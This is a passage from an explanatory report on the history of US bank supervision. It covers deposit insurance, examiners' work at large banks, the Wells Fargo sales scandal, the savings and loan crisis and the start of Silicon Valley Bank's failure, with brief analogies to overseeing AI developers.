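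### Why the arrangement lasted

The bankers changed their minds quickly. In April 1934, ten months after the American Bankers Association had asked for a veto, its executive council endorsed the temporary fund. When Congress gave banks the chance to withdraw that summer, only 21 commercial banks did.

Leaving federal insurance would have been risky even for a sound bank. From 1934, insured banks had to display a sign saying they were federally insured, and Congress intended the sign's absence to be conspicuous. By the end of that year, insured banks held 98 percent of the assets of licensed commercial banks, so an uninsured bank had to persuade customers to accept a risk they could easily avoid by banking elsewhere. Before 1920, depositors in Kansas and Nebraska had readily moved their money to banks insured by state funds, and a federal promise was far more believable than a state fund's.

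For decades, banks' premiums and the income from investing them also covered the FDIC's costs, so it did not have to ask Congress for money every year. By the end of 1948 it had repaid the original $289 million, and it later paid the Treasury about $81 million for the interest the government had lost. Because few banks failed, premiums could fall, and a refund scheme introduced in 1950 cut the effective rate from 8.3 cents per $100 of deposits to 3.7 cents.

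The agencies lasted too, even though their duties overlapped. Marriner Eccles, who chaired the Federal Reserve Board under Roosevelt, wanted the Federal Reserve to be the only federal bank supervisor, and agreed to stay on only if Roosevelt supported the plan. According to American Affairs' *The Politics of Bank Supervision*, the same three agencies still share the work. Conti-Brown said at the Brookings event that Congress tends to respond to a crisis by berating supervisors for their failures and then giving them more discretion.

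### More insurance, with less steady examination

Congress has raised the insurance limit seven times.

| Date | Limit for each depositor at one bank |
|---|---|
| January 1934 | $2,500 |
| July 1934 | $5,000 |
| 1950 | $10,000 |
| 1966 | $15,000 |
| 1969 | $20,000 |
| 1974 | $40,000 |
| 1980 | $100,000 |
| 2008 | $250,000 |

The insurance limit rose a hundredfold between 1934 and 2008, while consumer prices rose about sixteenfold, so the limit was worth roughly six times as much at the end. Protection often went beyond the limit. The FDIC could arrange for a healthy bank to take over a failed one while the FDIC kept the bad assets, which protected every depositor, including those with balances above the limit.

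Conti-Brown and Vanatta point out that the deposit insurance limit has never come down, while supervision tightens and loosens in cycles. They doubt that Congress could count on supervision to expand along with insurance.

In 1938, after complaints that harsh examinations were discouraging lending during a recession, federal supervisors agreed to value most of a bank's bonds at the price recorded in its books, even if the market price had fallen. During the Second World War, the FDIC lost so many examiners to the armed forces and other agencies that it could not visit every bank annually, and it did not catch up until 1951. In the 1970s, it decided that small, well-managed banks no longer needed a full examination every year, so it could concentrate on riskier ones. Between 1969 and 1980, the insurance limit rose from $20,000 to $100,000.

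## How examiners work inside a large bank

At a small American bank, examiners judge the bank as of a particular date, write a report and leave. Some small banks can go 18 months between examinations. Sanneh (2026) reports in *Regulators allow more banks to opt for 18-month exam cycle* that as many as 188 community banks may qualify for this schedule under a new housing law. The largest banks have supervisors all year round. A resident examiner works full time on one large bank, usually in its offices.

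Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues (2017), economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, describe examiners' work in detail in *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions*. The New York Fed at the time supervised 12 of the country's 16 largest and most complex financial companies. The paper explains what supervisors do without judging how well it works, and most of its figures come from 2014. A large bank may have more than one team of examiners. At Wells Fargo, for example, the Federal Reserve supervises the parent company, while the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises the national bank it owns.

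### A year of supervision

In 2014 the New York Fed's teams ranged from 8 to 21 people and averaged 12. A senior officer led each team and dealt with the company's chief executive and directors. Financial analysts followed the company's earnings, capital and cash, and met its chief financial officer. Others specialised in particular lines of business or in matters such as governance and pay. On average, another nine specialists in credit, liquidity and other risks worked with each team, so about twenty people followed a company that might have 200,000 employees. Across the Federal Reserve, supervision employed about 4,500 people in 2015, roughly 50 percent more than before the financial crisis, according to Lucca and Townsend.

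At the start of the year, the team lists the main risks the company faces and decides which to study in depth. A committee of officials from across the Federal Reserve sets the final priorities. The company does not see this plan. The team usually has more work than it has time for, so anything left out of the plan can go unexamined for a year.

Routine monitoring takes up most of the team's time. Supervisors receive daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports on the company's performance and risks, and they can ask for any other report it produces. They pay particular attention to reports written for directors and senior managers, which show what the people making decisions knew. Nobody can read every report closely, so supervisors mainly look for changes. In regular meetings, they might ask a manager, "How did you get comfortable with that decision?" They often ask several people the same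 question, because inconsistent answers can be a sign of trouble.

If something looks wrong, the team can ask for more data and test a few transactions, or it can begin a formal examination. In a formal examination of loans to property developers, for example, the team notifies the bank in writing, requests information, and writes a memo listing the questions it wants to answer. Examiners then pull individual loan files and check whether the bank followed its own policies (transaction testing). They present their conclusions to managers at a closing meeting and send a formal report. Supervisors often prefer the informal approach because it is quicker, although a formal examination has staff time set aside for it.

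About half of the teams' work involves comparing companies. In 2016 the Federal Reserve reviewed the capital plans of 33 companies together and could restrict dividends at any company whose plan it rejected. Comparisons help a team that has spent years with one bank notice when that bank's habits are unusual.

When supervisors want a bank to fix something, they usually issue a finding, formally called a "matter requiring attention" or, if it is urgent, a "matter requiring immediate attention". The finding describes the problem and sets a deadline. The bank typically writes a plan, and the supervisors check whether the bank has carried it out. Between January 2011 and November 2014, the largest companies supervised by the New York Fed received about 1,500 findings, more than a hundred each. The less urgent ones that supervisors had closed by the end of that period had taken an average of 1.4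 years to resolve. Nearly half were still open.

At the end of the year, the team uses this work to propose a rating. Other officials review the proposal, and the committee approves the ratings of all the largest companies at about the same time to keep them consistent. Holding companies have their own rating system, while the bank gets a CAMELS rating, a score from 1 (best) to 5 for each of six things: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Examiners also use their judgment to give the bank an overall score. On 4 December 2026 the council that coordinates the banking agencies, FFIEC (2026), announced final revisions that keep the six components but focus them on risks that could materially affect a bank's finances. The agencies have not yet adopted them.

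### The right to look and the duty of secrecy

Federal law lets examiners of national banks look thoroughly into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. The FDIC and the Federal Reserve have similar powers. Anyone who corruptly obstructs an examination can go to prison for up to five years. Congress has also let banks show their supervisors confidential legal advice without losing the right to withhold it from people who sue them, which removes one good reason for a bank to keep documents from examiners.

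The agency owns the examination report, though the bank keeps a copy. The bank can show it to its directors and, under certain conditions, to its lawyers and auditors, but it generally can't publish it, and it can't advertise a good rating. The agencies warn that unauthorised disclosure may count as theft of government property, which carries a maximum sentence of ten years. A separate law covers examiners who reveal details of a bank's borrowers.

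These rules are enforced. In 2014 a Goldman Sachs employee who had previously worked at the New York Fed obtained confidential documents from a former colleague who still worked there. Both men pleaded guilty to criminal charges. Goldman paid $50 million to New York State's financial regulator in 2015 and $36.3 million to the Federal Reserve in 2016.

Courts also recognise a bank examination privilege, which lets an agency withhold its supervisors' opinions and recommendations from people suing a bank. The privilege belongs to the agency, so the bank cannot waive it. It does not cover purely factual material, and a judge can override it for a good enough reason. In a 1992 case involving the Comptroller, the federal appeals court in Washington said that supervision depends on continuing, informal exchange between banks and their supervisors, and that this exchange would suffer if either side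 expected its words to appear in court.

Secrecy makes it easier for banks to be candid. A bank that discovers a flaw in how it measures losses can tell its examiner without also telling its competitors, its depositors and anyone thinking of suing it. Secrecy also reduces the risk that supervision will cause a run. A published rating of 4 might frighten depositors, as the Reconstruction Finance Corporation's list of borrowers did in 1932.

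The drawback is that outsiders can hardly check the supervisors' work. Eisenbach and colleagues counted about 1,540 supervisory actions of all kinds against the New York Fed's largest companies from 2011 to 2014. Only about 20 were formal actions of the sort the Federal Reserve usually publishes. An investor who read every public order would have seen little more than 1 percent of the total, and could not have told whether a bank with no public orders was well run or had a supervisor reluctant to act.

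The agencies may relax some of these rules. Morrison Foerster's *Monthly Deposits* (2026) describes proposals by the FDIC in June and the OCC in August that would allow certain disclosures without the agency's prior approval. Both proposals also seek to clarify the rules on non-public information. The OCC's would define confidential supervisory information as a separate category that includes examination reports, supervisory letters and the agency's internal memos.

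### From an informal comment to closure

Most supervision relies on the possibility of stronger measures that the agencies seldom use. The table lists the main ones, roughly in order of severity.

| Measure | What it does | Usually public? |
|---|---|---|
| Informal comment | Tells managers about a concern | No |
| Supervisory finding | Requires the bank to fix a problem by a deadline | No |
| Memorandum of understanding | Records an agreement to fix several problems, often with restrictions in the meantime | No |
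| Written agreement or cease-and-desist order | Legally requires the bank to change its conduct | Yes |
| Fine | Penalises the bank or an individual | Yes |
| Removal order | Forces a manager or director out of the bank | Yes |
| Growth limit | Stops the bank from expanding until it fixes its problems | Yes, if part of a formal order |
| Termination of insurance | Ends the FDIC's guarantee of deposits | Yes |
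| Closure | Puts the bank into receivership | Yes |

Supervisors can skip steps if a problem is serious enough. In February 2018, for instance, the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017. The limit remained in place until June 2025.

Supervisors' most drastic powers, closing a bank and ending its insurance, came first. Tarullo's *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* explains that the Comptroller could at first close a badly run national bank only if it had also broken the law. Congress added cease-and-desist orders and the power to remove bank officials in 1966, then fines in 1978. After the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, it began to require supervisors to take certain steps when a bank's capital fell too low.

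A threat to close a bank over a minor problem is hard to believe. The intermediate measures gave supervisors threats they could carry out, so banks had more reason to listen when an examiner merely commented on something. But supervisors still have to decide when a practice is "unsafe or unsound", and Tarullo points out that Congress has never specified how safe a bank should be. *Safety and soundness rule puts nonmaterial risk onus on banks* (Sanneh, 2026) describes how the OCC and the FDIC raised the threshold for formal criticism in August 2026.

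### What a rating is worth to a bank

The CAMELS rating connects examination to the benefits banks receive from the government. A poor rating makes deposit insurance more expensive, can stop a bank from expanding, and may cut it off from the Federal Reserve's cheapest emergency loans.

Since the 1990s, a bank's insurance premium has depended partly on the examiners' judgment. The FDIC's schedule from 2023 sets initial annual rates for established small banks, charged on roughly a bank's assets minus its capital. The rate is 5 to 18 cents per $100 for a bank rated 1 or 2, and 18 to 32 cents for one rated 4 or 5. On $5 billion, the stronger bank pays $2.5 million to $9 million a year and the weaker one $9 million to $16 million, before some adjustments. For large banks, the ratings are one part of a longer formula.

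Ratings also affect what a company may own. By law, a bank can belong to the same group as an investment bank only if it is "well managed", which includes having an overall rating of 1 or 2. Banks need approval for mergers too, and an agency can refuse if it doubts the managers. This gives supervisors leverage that an ordinary finding does not, and Tarullo observes that banks may fix problems more diligently around the time of a merger application.

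The third benefit is access to the discount window. Its ordinary loan, primary credit, is for banks in generally sound condition, and the Federal Reserve asks few questions about how they will use the money. Under the Federal Reserve's guidelines, a bank with adequate capital and an examination rating of 1, 2 or 3 normally qualifies. A bank rated 4 normally doesn't qualify unless newer evidence shows it has recovered, and a bank rated 5 doesn't qualify. Weaker banks may be able to get secondary credit, which usually has an interest rate half a percentage point higher and comes with closer oversight. These rules are a practical version of Bagehot's advice to lend freely only to solvent banks. The Federal Reserve may have to decide on a loan within hours, and it can do so because examiners have already assessed the borrower.

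### What the examiners knew at Wells Fargo

The Wells Fargo sales scandal shows that having examiners on hand can accomplish little. Executives pressed branch employees to sell each household an average of eight products, under the slogan "Going for Gr-Eight". To meet their targets, employees opened accounts customers had not asked for and sometimes forged signatures. They may have opened as many as 2 million fake accounts, according to Fox Business' *Bank Regulator Rips Its Own Supervision of Wells Fargo Sales Practices*. In September 2016 the OCC, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the city and county of Los Angeles imposed penalties totalling $185 million.

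The OCC's examiners had known about the complaints for almost seven years. *Prior to 2015, OCC Missed Opportunities to Analyze and Address Inappropriate Sales* (2020), an audit by the Treasury's inspector general, dates their knowledge to December 2009, when an examiner read an internal report listing 521 complaints of sales violations. The next month, examiners asked Carrie Tolstedt, the executive who ran the branches, about some 700 whistleblower cases. She said the number was high because the bank's culture encouraged valid complaints, which the bank then investigated and dealt with.

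The OCC's review of its own work, *Lessons Learned Review of Supervision of Sales Practices at Wells Fargo* (2017), found no evidence that examiners had looked for the cause of the complaints after a meeting about them. In September 2010 the examiners wrote that they knew of no assessment of the risks created by the bank's eight-product sales goal, but they did not require one.

In a March 2010 finding, examiners told Wells Fargo to build a company-wide system for managing complaints. But they sent the finding to managers rather than the board, delayed the follow-up, and closed it in October 2013 although the bank had not fully corrected the problem. They moved the remaining work into a broader finding with a deadline of January 2016. Also in October 2013, the Los Angeles Times published the first of two articles about the bank's sales practices.

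Examiners also planned to test the sales incentives, then dropped those plans. They had scheduled a 66-day review of pay for employees below the executive level in 2011, but replaced it with a 20-day review of how the bank's internal auditors covered pay. In 2013 they planned to test individual complaints about the branches, but did only a "high level" review, partly because they were short of staff. In a letter to the bank in January 2014, after both newspaper articles, they reported no features of the pay programme that would encourage aggressive selling.

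That month, bank executives told the examiners that the bank had fired 30 people. The examiners considered this insignificant at a company with about 200,000 employees and added a review of sales practices to the following year's plan. The OCC later alleged that the branch division was dismissing 1,000 to 2,000 employees a year for sales misconduct. The examiners reviewed the bank's oversight of sales in February 2015, three months before Los Angeles sued, and issued five findings on sales practices in June.

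Wells Fargo later admitted that some leaders of the branch division had played down the problem during the 2015 examinations. In 2023, Tolstedt pleaded guilty to obstructing a bank examination through a memo for the OCC that left out how many employees had lost their jobs over sales misconduct. Deception therefore explains part of the failure in 2015, but much less about the previous five years, when the examiners received the same reports on internal complaints as the bank's directors.

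The OCC's reviewers concluded that the examiners had paid too much attention to whether the bank had a process for handling complaints and too little to the content of the complaints. They also criticised the examiners for reaching conclusions without testing. In July 2010, examiners did sample 14 complaints and declared the handling of them satisfactory, but the reviewers could not find a record of the sample. Between 2012 and 2016, the OCC's complaints unit sent the supervisors 14 whistleblower cases about sales practices, and the supervisors' files had no documentation for eight of them.

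The examiners gave Treasury OIG several explanations. They had other priorities after the financial crisis, including two major enforcement orders against the bank, and the compliance team was understaffed. They planned their work 6 to 18 months ahead, and any change needed approval from senior officials. They also saw little danger in checking accounts since, as they put it, banks don't fail because of deposit products.

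That last explanation makes sense for someone protecting an insurance fund. Fake accounts harm customers and embarrass a bank, but they are unlikely to make it insolvent. The examiners set their priorities by what they thought supervision was for, and working closely with the bank did not change them. Evaluators with the employee-like access that Amodei has promised at Anthropic could make the same mistake if they checked that the company had a procedure for handling warnings but didn't investigate any of the warnings.

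### Capture and attempts to prevent it

The examiners also explained that they had trusted Wells Fargo, because it had a solid reputation and its executives' answers had seemed "reasonable and unrehearsed". Such trust may be an early sign of regulatory capture or an ordinary mistake by busy people. It is unclear from the record which it was, although the shortage of staff and the rigid planning would have caused trouble even for a sceptical team.

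The New York Fed had considered the same problem a few years earlier. In 2009 its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, to investigate why its supervisors had not done more before the financial crisis. Beim interviewed staff and wrote a confidential study, *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision*, which later became public. Some employees told him that supervisors had been too deferential to banks, and so had looked for problems and followed them up less aggressively. One said that regulatory capture was visible within three weeks of starting the job.

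Beim also found problems inside the New York Fed that had little to do with the banks. Employees were afraid to contradict their superiors, and the search for consensus slowed decisions and weakened conclusions. Beim recommended hiring people who would speak their minds and encouraging them to disagree. The interviews can't show how common capture was, and people looking back on a crisis may judge their colleagues harshly. But the interviews suggest that examiners can see a problem clearly and still fail to get their agency to act.

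The New York Fed hired Carmen Segarra in 2011 to examine Goldman Sachs and dismissed her seven months later. Segarra said she was dismissed for refusing to soften her conclusion that Goldman lacked a proper policy on conflicts of interest. The New York Fed denied this, and a court dismissed her lawsuit without deciding who was right about Goldman. In 2014 the news organisation ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published excerpts from 46 hours of conversations she had secretly recorded, in which some supervisors seemed reluctant to confront the bank.

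Rotation is one of the oldest remedies. The Federal Reserve requires the senior officer on a large company's team to move on after five years, with rare exceptions, and the New York Fed applies the same limit to the rest of the team. Its senior officers have moved much sooner, after an average of 2.3 years, according to Eisenbach and colleagues. Moving so soon may keep them independent, but it also leaves them knowing less about the company. Bennett's case for supervising AI companies relies on the understanding that supervisors gain by following one company continuously. A senior officer who stays for 2.3 years sees about two annual plans and may leave before the bank has fixed the problems they found.

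Cooling-off periods are meant to keep examiners from favoring a bank in the hope of a job there. Under a 2004 law, a senior examiner who leaves the government must wait a year before accepting pay from a bank he or she recently supervised. The Federal Reserve extended the restriction to more of its staff in 2016. The rule does not stop an examiner from joining a competitor. The Goldman employee in the 2014 leak, for example, had supervised a different bank.

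Before 2011, the New York Fed's specialists in particular risks moved from bank to bank. The New York Fed then began assigning them to individual companies, and the share who spent at least two thirds of their time on one company rose from less than 5 percent to more than 30 percent. This gave them a better understanding of each business but also brought them closer to the people they were supposed to challenge. They met weekly with specialists from other teams to compare what they were seeing.

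The New York Fed began moving its teams out of the banks. Team members spent roughly 90 percent of their working hours on site during the previous decade, but only about 55 percent in 2014. They could now read most of a bank's internal reports from their own offices, and managers hoped that working alongside other supervisors would make them more independent. Tarullo doubts that better organisation alone can solve the problem. Senior officials find it hard to tell whether an examiner is doing a good job, so they impose plans and procedures, which can discourage examiners from using their own judgment. At Wells Fargo, the examiners said they could have reviewed sales practices in 2014, but the plan for that year was already full.

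## The savings and loan collapse of the 1980s

The sales scandal at Wells Fargo never threatened the deposit insurance fund, but in the 1980s weak supervision helped bankrupt a separate federal fund that insured savings and loan associations (S&Ls). S&Ls took in savings and lent the money to home buyers. They had their own supervisor, the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, which also ran their insurer, the Federal Savings and Loan Insurance Corporation (FSLIC).

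### How rising interest rates made S&Ls insolvent

An S&L's mortgages paid a fixed rate for decades, but its depositors could leave whenever they found a better rate elsewhere. Suppose an S&L has made a $100,000 mortgage loan at 8 percent and pays its depositors 6 percent. It earns $2,000 a year before other costs. If it has to pay 11 percent to keep the deposits, it loses $3,000 a year. Selling the mortgage doesn't help, because a buyer who can get a higher rate on new loans might pay only $80,000 for it.

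When interest rates rose sharply after 1979, federal ceilings on deposit rates kept S&Ls from matching them, and savers moved their money to investment funds without ceilings. Congress began phasing out the ceilings in 1980, which helped S&Ls keep deposits but made those deposits more expensive. According to the FDIC's *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*, the industry earned $781 million in 1980 and lost more than $4 billion in each of the next two years.

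| End of year | Insolvent S&Ls | Assets of insolvent S&Ls | FSLIC's reserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 43 | $0.4 billion | $6.5 billion |
| 1982 | 415 | $220 billion | $6.3 billion |
| 1984 | 695 | $360 billion | $5.6 billion |
| 1986 | 672 | $343 billion | −$6.3 billion |
| 1988 | 508 | $297 billion | −$75 billion |

### More insurance and riskier investments

Congress raised the deposit insurance limit from $40,000 to $100,000 in 1980 with little debate. The Senate had proposed $50,000, and the FDIC's chairman had testified that adjusting for inflation would bring the limit to about $60,000. House and Senate negotiators chose $100,000 at a late-night meeting, according to the FDIC's *Banking Legislation and Regulation*. Many in Congress wanted to draw deposits into S&Ls, whose trade association called the change "particularly helpful".

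The same law gave federally chartered S&Ls more freedom to lend to property developers. In 1982 Congress also removed the limit on the size of a loan relative to the property's value, so an S&L could lend a developer the full appraised value of a project. The federal judge Stanley Sporkin (1990) wrote in *Lincoln Sav. and Loan Ass'n v. Wall* that Congress hoped deregulation would attract private money to failing S&Ls and spare taxpayers a bailout.

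Some states went further, partly to stop S&Ls from switching to federal charters. From 1983 California let state-chartered S&Ls invest in real estate without limit, although the state's supervisory staff had shrunk from 178 to 44 in five years. California collected fees from these S&Ls, while the federal insurer covered their losses.

The Bank Board cut the capital it required from 5 percent of insured deposits to 3 percent. New S&Ls had 20 years to reach 3 percent, so they needed only about 0.15 percent in the first year. Owners who put in the minimum of $2 million could build an S&L with $1.3 billion in assets by the end of that year. In 1982 the Bank Board also dropped a rule that required an S&L to have at least 400 shareholders. A property developer could now own an S&L outright, and could even pay for it with land.

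### Weaker examination and looser accounting

The Bank Board was poorly equipped to supervise these new owners. Its examiners earned an average of $24,775 in 1984, compared with $32,505 at the FDIC and $37,900 at the Federal Reserve, and S&Ls often hired away the experienced ones. A supervisor of AI developers would have to compete with far higher private salaries. The Reagan administration wanted a smaller government and encouraged all the banking agencies to reduce their examination staff, even though the industry paid for them. The Bank Board felt this pressure most because the White House budget office closely monitored its budget and staffing. In the district that included Texas, the number of examinations fell by a third after the regional office moved to Dallas in 1983.

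Examiners also had little influence over what happened after they filed a report. They worked for the Bank Board in Washington, but the officials who could act on their findings worked for regional Home Loan Banks, which the S&Ls owned. Indiana's banks had also helped choose their supervisors in the 1830s, but they had to pay when another member failed, while S&Ls had much less at stake in one another's failures. Until 1987, examiners could not classify an S&L's loans by the likelihood of repayment. Through 1984 the Bank Board generally had only five enforcement lawyers, so it pursued only its strongest cases.

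New accounting rules then hid much of the damage. Suppose a healthy S&L took over a failing one that had mortgages worth $80,000 and owed depositors $100,000. The buyer could record the missing $20,000 as an asset called goodwill. From 1982 it could write off the goodwill over as long as 40 years, or $500 a year. Meanwhile it recorded the $20,000 discount on the mortgages as income over about 10 years, or $2,000 a year, so its reported profits were $1,500 a year higher during that time.

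By the end of 1983, goodwill made up two thirds of the industry's official capital. The Bank Board based enforcement on official capital, so this limited its ability to act. At the end of 1984, only 71 S&Ls were insolvent under the official rules, but 695 were insolvent if intangible assets are excluded.

### Why the owners gambled

Moral hazard was strongest at insolvent S&Ls, whose owners had little left to lose. Brokers could supply them with money by splitting large sums into insured deposits of $100,000 at many S&Ls. Empire Savings and Loan, near Dallas, paid about 1 percentage point more than commercial banks on large deposits. Its assets grew from $13 million to more than $300 million between 1981 and 1983, and it failed in March 1984.

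Loans to developers were especially attractive because they could produce profits on paper immediately. Suppose a developer needed $1 million for two years, and the S&L charged $240,000 in interest and a $40,000 fee. The S&L would lend $1.28 million and pay itself the extra $280,000 out of the loan. It could then report income before the developer had paid anything, and the owners could take some of the cash as dividends or salaries. As long as the S&L kept growing, fees from new loans could hide losses on old ones.

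Some owners committed fraud, but the FDIC thinks that risky development lending was probably the main cause of failures after 1982. Few S&L managers had the experience to do this lending well. Insolvent S&Ls also hurt sound institutions by bidding for the same deposits. In Texas, even well-capitalised banks had to pay an extra half a percentage point or more in interest.

### Why insolvent S&Ls stayed open

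Officials defended forbearance by arguing that S&Ls would recover once interest rates fell, and many did become profitable again in 1983. But insolvent S&Ls still held 35 percent of the industry's assets, and the Bank Board let them keep growing.

FSLIC could not afford to close the insolvent S&Ls. Closing an S&L meant finding money for its depositors immediately, while leaving it open added nothing to that year's federal deficit. The Reagan administration opposed spending cash on the problem and didn't want to alarm the public by closing many S&Ls at once. When the Bank Board tried to restrain the fastest-growing S&Ls, key members of Congress sided with the owners.

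The industry, which had many allies in Congress, also fought attempts to refinance FSLIC in 1986 and 1987. Congress finally passed a law in 1987 that let FSLIC borrow $10.8 billion, but no more than $3.75 billion in any year. In 1988 FSLIC dealt with 222 S&Ls by using promissory notes, guarantees and tax breaks for the buyers, all of which cost more than cash would have.

Forbearance does not always end this badly, as the rescue of weak banks in 1934 showed. In the early 1980s the FDIC tried forbearance with mutual savings banks, which had lost money for the same reason as the S&Ls. The FDIC could afford to close the worst of them, and it restricted the growth of others. The eventual losses were far smaller than those from the S&Ls.

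### Lincoln Savings and the Keating Five

At Lincoln Savings and Loan in California, examiners found the problem and their superiors held them back. A property company run by Charles Keating bought Lincoln for $51 million in February 1984. Lincoln then had about $1 billion in assets, funded by insured deposits, and mostly made home loans. The company told regulators it expected to keep Lincoln's managers, but it soon replaced them and moved Lincoln's money into land, shares and high-risk bonds. Sporkin found that Lincoln also sent its parent $94 million to cover taxes Lincoln did not owe.

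Examiners reported in March 1986 that Lincoln had $1.2 billion in direct investments, twice what the rules allowed. They also found poor records and unreliable appraisals. The FDIC did not supervise Lincoln, but its chairman later asked his own examiners to read the report. According to Seidman (1989), in *Lincoln Savings and Loan Association of California*, the FDIC examiners would have sought an immediate order to stop Lincoln's hazardous operations.

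Keating had donated or raised large sums for five senators, who became known as the Keating Five: Alan Cranston, Dennis DeConcini, John Glenn, John McCain and Donald Riegle. In April 1987 four of them met Edwin Gray, the Bank Board's chairman. Gray testified that they offered to get Lincoln to make more home loans if regulators stopped pressing it to give up speculative investments. The senators denied this, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Five Senators Face Ethics Inquiry Over Lincoln S&L*. A week later, all five met the San Francisco regulators responsible for Lincoln.

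The San Francisco office recommended in May 1987 that the government seize Lincoln. Gray's successor, Danny Wall, rejected the recommendation and took the case away from that office. Two San Francisco officials testified that Lincoln's own lawyers then helped draft a supervisory agreement that allowed it to make more risky investments (Los Angeles Times, *Top Regulator Blocked S&L Seizure, Panel Told*, 1989). Wall had questioned the San Francisco office's competence and objectivity.

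By July 1988, new examiners had classified $800 million of Lincoln's assets as troubled, up from $47 million in 1986, but Lincoln still met its capital requirement. The government took control in April 1989 and found Lincoln insolvent by about $800 million. The Los Angeles Times (1991) put the eventual cost to taxpayers at $2.6 billion.

The Senate Ethics Committee found in 1991 that Cranston had solicited $994,000 from Keating while agreeing to help him with regulators, and called this "an impermissible pattern of conduct". It criticised the other four senators but found they had broken no rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ethics Panel Says Cranston Broke Rules in Keating Ties* (1991). It is hard to know how much the senators influenced Wall, who had his own reasons to distrust the San Francisco office. The examiners had enough information to recommend a takeover almost two years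 before it happened, but they needed Washington's permission to act.

### What the collapse cost

Congress created a temporary agency, the Resolution Trust Corporation (RTC), in 1989 to deal with the remaining failures. In *The Cost of the Savings and Loan Crisis*, FDIC researchers Curry and Shibut count 1,043 failures from 1986 to 1995, almost a third of the S&Ls open at the start. They divide the cost as follows.

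| | Taxpayers | S&L industry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 296 failures handled by FSLIC | $41.0 billion | $22.0 billion | $63.0 billion |
| 747 failures handled by the RTC | $75.6 billion | $7.1 billion | $82.7 billion |
| Tax breaks and extra borrowing costs | $7.3 billion | None | $7.3 billion |
| Total (rounded separately) | $123.8 billion | $29.1 billion | $152.9 billion |

Taxpayers therefore paid 81 percent. Some estimates of the cost were two or three times as high because they included decades of interest on the money the government borrowed. Curry and Shibut leave out the interest, arguing that a $100,000 house still costs $100,000 if the buyer takes out a mortgage.

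A national commission later estimated that closing the insolvent S&Ls in early 1983 would have cost about $25 billion, or a sixth of the final bill. That estimate rests on a rough assumption about how insolvent they were, and the later fall in property prices would have destroyed some S&Ls anyway. Even so, delay was clearly expensive. Infrequent examinations and lax accounting also left the government unsure how much it owed. Partly for that reason, the George H. W. Bush administration's 1989 estimate that the RTC's work would cost about $50 billion was too low.

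### The repairs of 1989 and 1991

In 1989 Congress abolished the Bank Board and FSLIC. A new Office of Thrift Supervision took over supervising S&Ls, while the FDIC took over insuring them and became a backup supervisor. Congress also gave S&Ls five years to stop counting existing goodwill as capital. Some had acquired failing institutions because regulators promised that the goodwill would count, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1996 that the government had broken its contracts with them.

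A second law, passed in 1991, covered banks as well as S&Ls. It required a full on-site examination every 12 months, or every 18 months for small institutions in good condition, and directed the FDIC to charge riskier institutions higher premiums. It also introduced prompt corrective action, a set of steps that supervisors must take as a bank's capital falls.

The system sorts banks into five categories by their capital. A bank in the third category, "undercapitalized", must limit its growth and submit a plan to rebuild its capital. In the fourth, supervisors can replace a bank's directors and restrict the interest it pays on deposits. A bank enters the last category when its tangible capital falls to 2 percent of its assets. Supervisors then normally have 90 days to appoint a receiver or conservator, and they must justify any other course.

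Congress had encouraged forbearance in the early 1980s, but by 1991 it no longer trusted supervisors to decide how long a failing bank should stay open. Fixed triggers make it harder for a senator to ask for more time, and they give a supervisor a good reason to refuse. They should also protect the insurer. If a bank has assets of 100 and debts of 98, closing it promptly should cost the insurer little or nothing. But if its loans are worth 10 less than its books show, the insurer could lose 8.

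### Capital as a late signal

*Deposit Insurance* (2007), by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, reviewed the system when banks were prospering and hardly any had failed for years. It found that supervisors generally applied the rules properly and had usually responded to problems before a bank's capital fell. But it warned that capital is a lagging indicator, a weakness that later failures exposed. A bank can make bad loans for years before it records the losses, and fast growth and high fees can make it look healthy in the meantime.

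More than 300 insured institutions failed in the next few years, costing the insurance fund almost $60 billion, according to the GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011). A severe recession would have caused losses under any system, but closing banks before their capital ran out was supposed to keep the insurer's losses small.

An alternative is to set triggers that respond earlier. The 1991 law included standards for management, pay and asset quality, but gave supervisors more discretion when a bank fell short of these than when it fell short on capital. The GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) urged Congress to consider requiring action based on warning signs such as interest rate risk, concentrated lending and poor management. These are harder to measure than capital, and anyone designing triggers for AI developers would face a similar difficulty. Congress had already told the Federal Reserve in 2010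 to develop earlier triggers for large bank holding companies. The Federal Reserve proposed a rule in 2012 but never completed it.

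## The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) had insured deposits, could borrow from the Federal Reserve's discount window, and had about 20 supervisors assigned to it. At the end of 2022, its capital was 12 percent of its risk-weighted assets, compared with an average of 10 percent at similar banks. It failed ten weeks later. The corrective steps that Congress made mandatory in 1991 were never triggered, because only low capital triggers them.

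### Start-up money in long-term bonds

SVB served start-ups and the venture capital firms that invest in them. Start-ups deposited the money they had raised and drew it down to pay their staff. When venture investment boomed, SVB's deposits grew rapidly. The bank's parent company grew by 271 percent between the end of 2018 and the end of 2021, while the banking industry grew by 29 percent, according to *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*, a chapter of the Federal Reserve's April 2023 review.

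About 94 percent of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits were uninsured at the end of 2022, compared with 41 percent at similar banks. A start-up with $10 million in its account was insured for only $250,000.

SVB put much of the money into bonds. Its holdings rose from $23 billion in 2018 to $125 billion in 2021, according to the Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023). Most were government bonds or mortgage bonds backed by government agencies, so default was unlikely. But many would not mature for ten years or more, so their prices would fall if interest rates rose. SVB planned to hold $98 billion of its bonds until they matured. Each percentage-point rise in market interest rates would lower their price by about 6 percent, or $6 billion.

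The Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate from 0.25 percent to 4.5 percent between March and December 2022. Over the year, SVB's unrealised loss on the bonds it meant to keep grew from $1.3 billion to $15.2 billion, almost as much as its capital of $15.5 billion. S&Ls had made much the same bet with mortgages forty years earlier, and accounting rules again made the losses look smaller. SVB disclosed the loss in its financial statements but could keep recording the bonds at roughly what it had paid for them. If it sold some of them, it would generally have to revalue them all.

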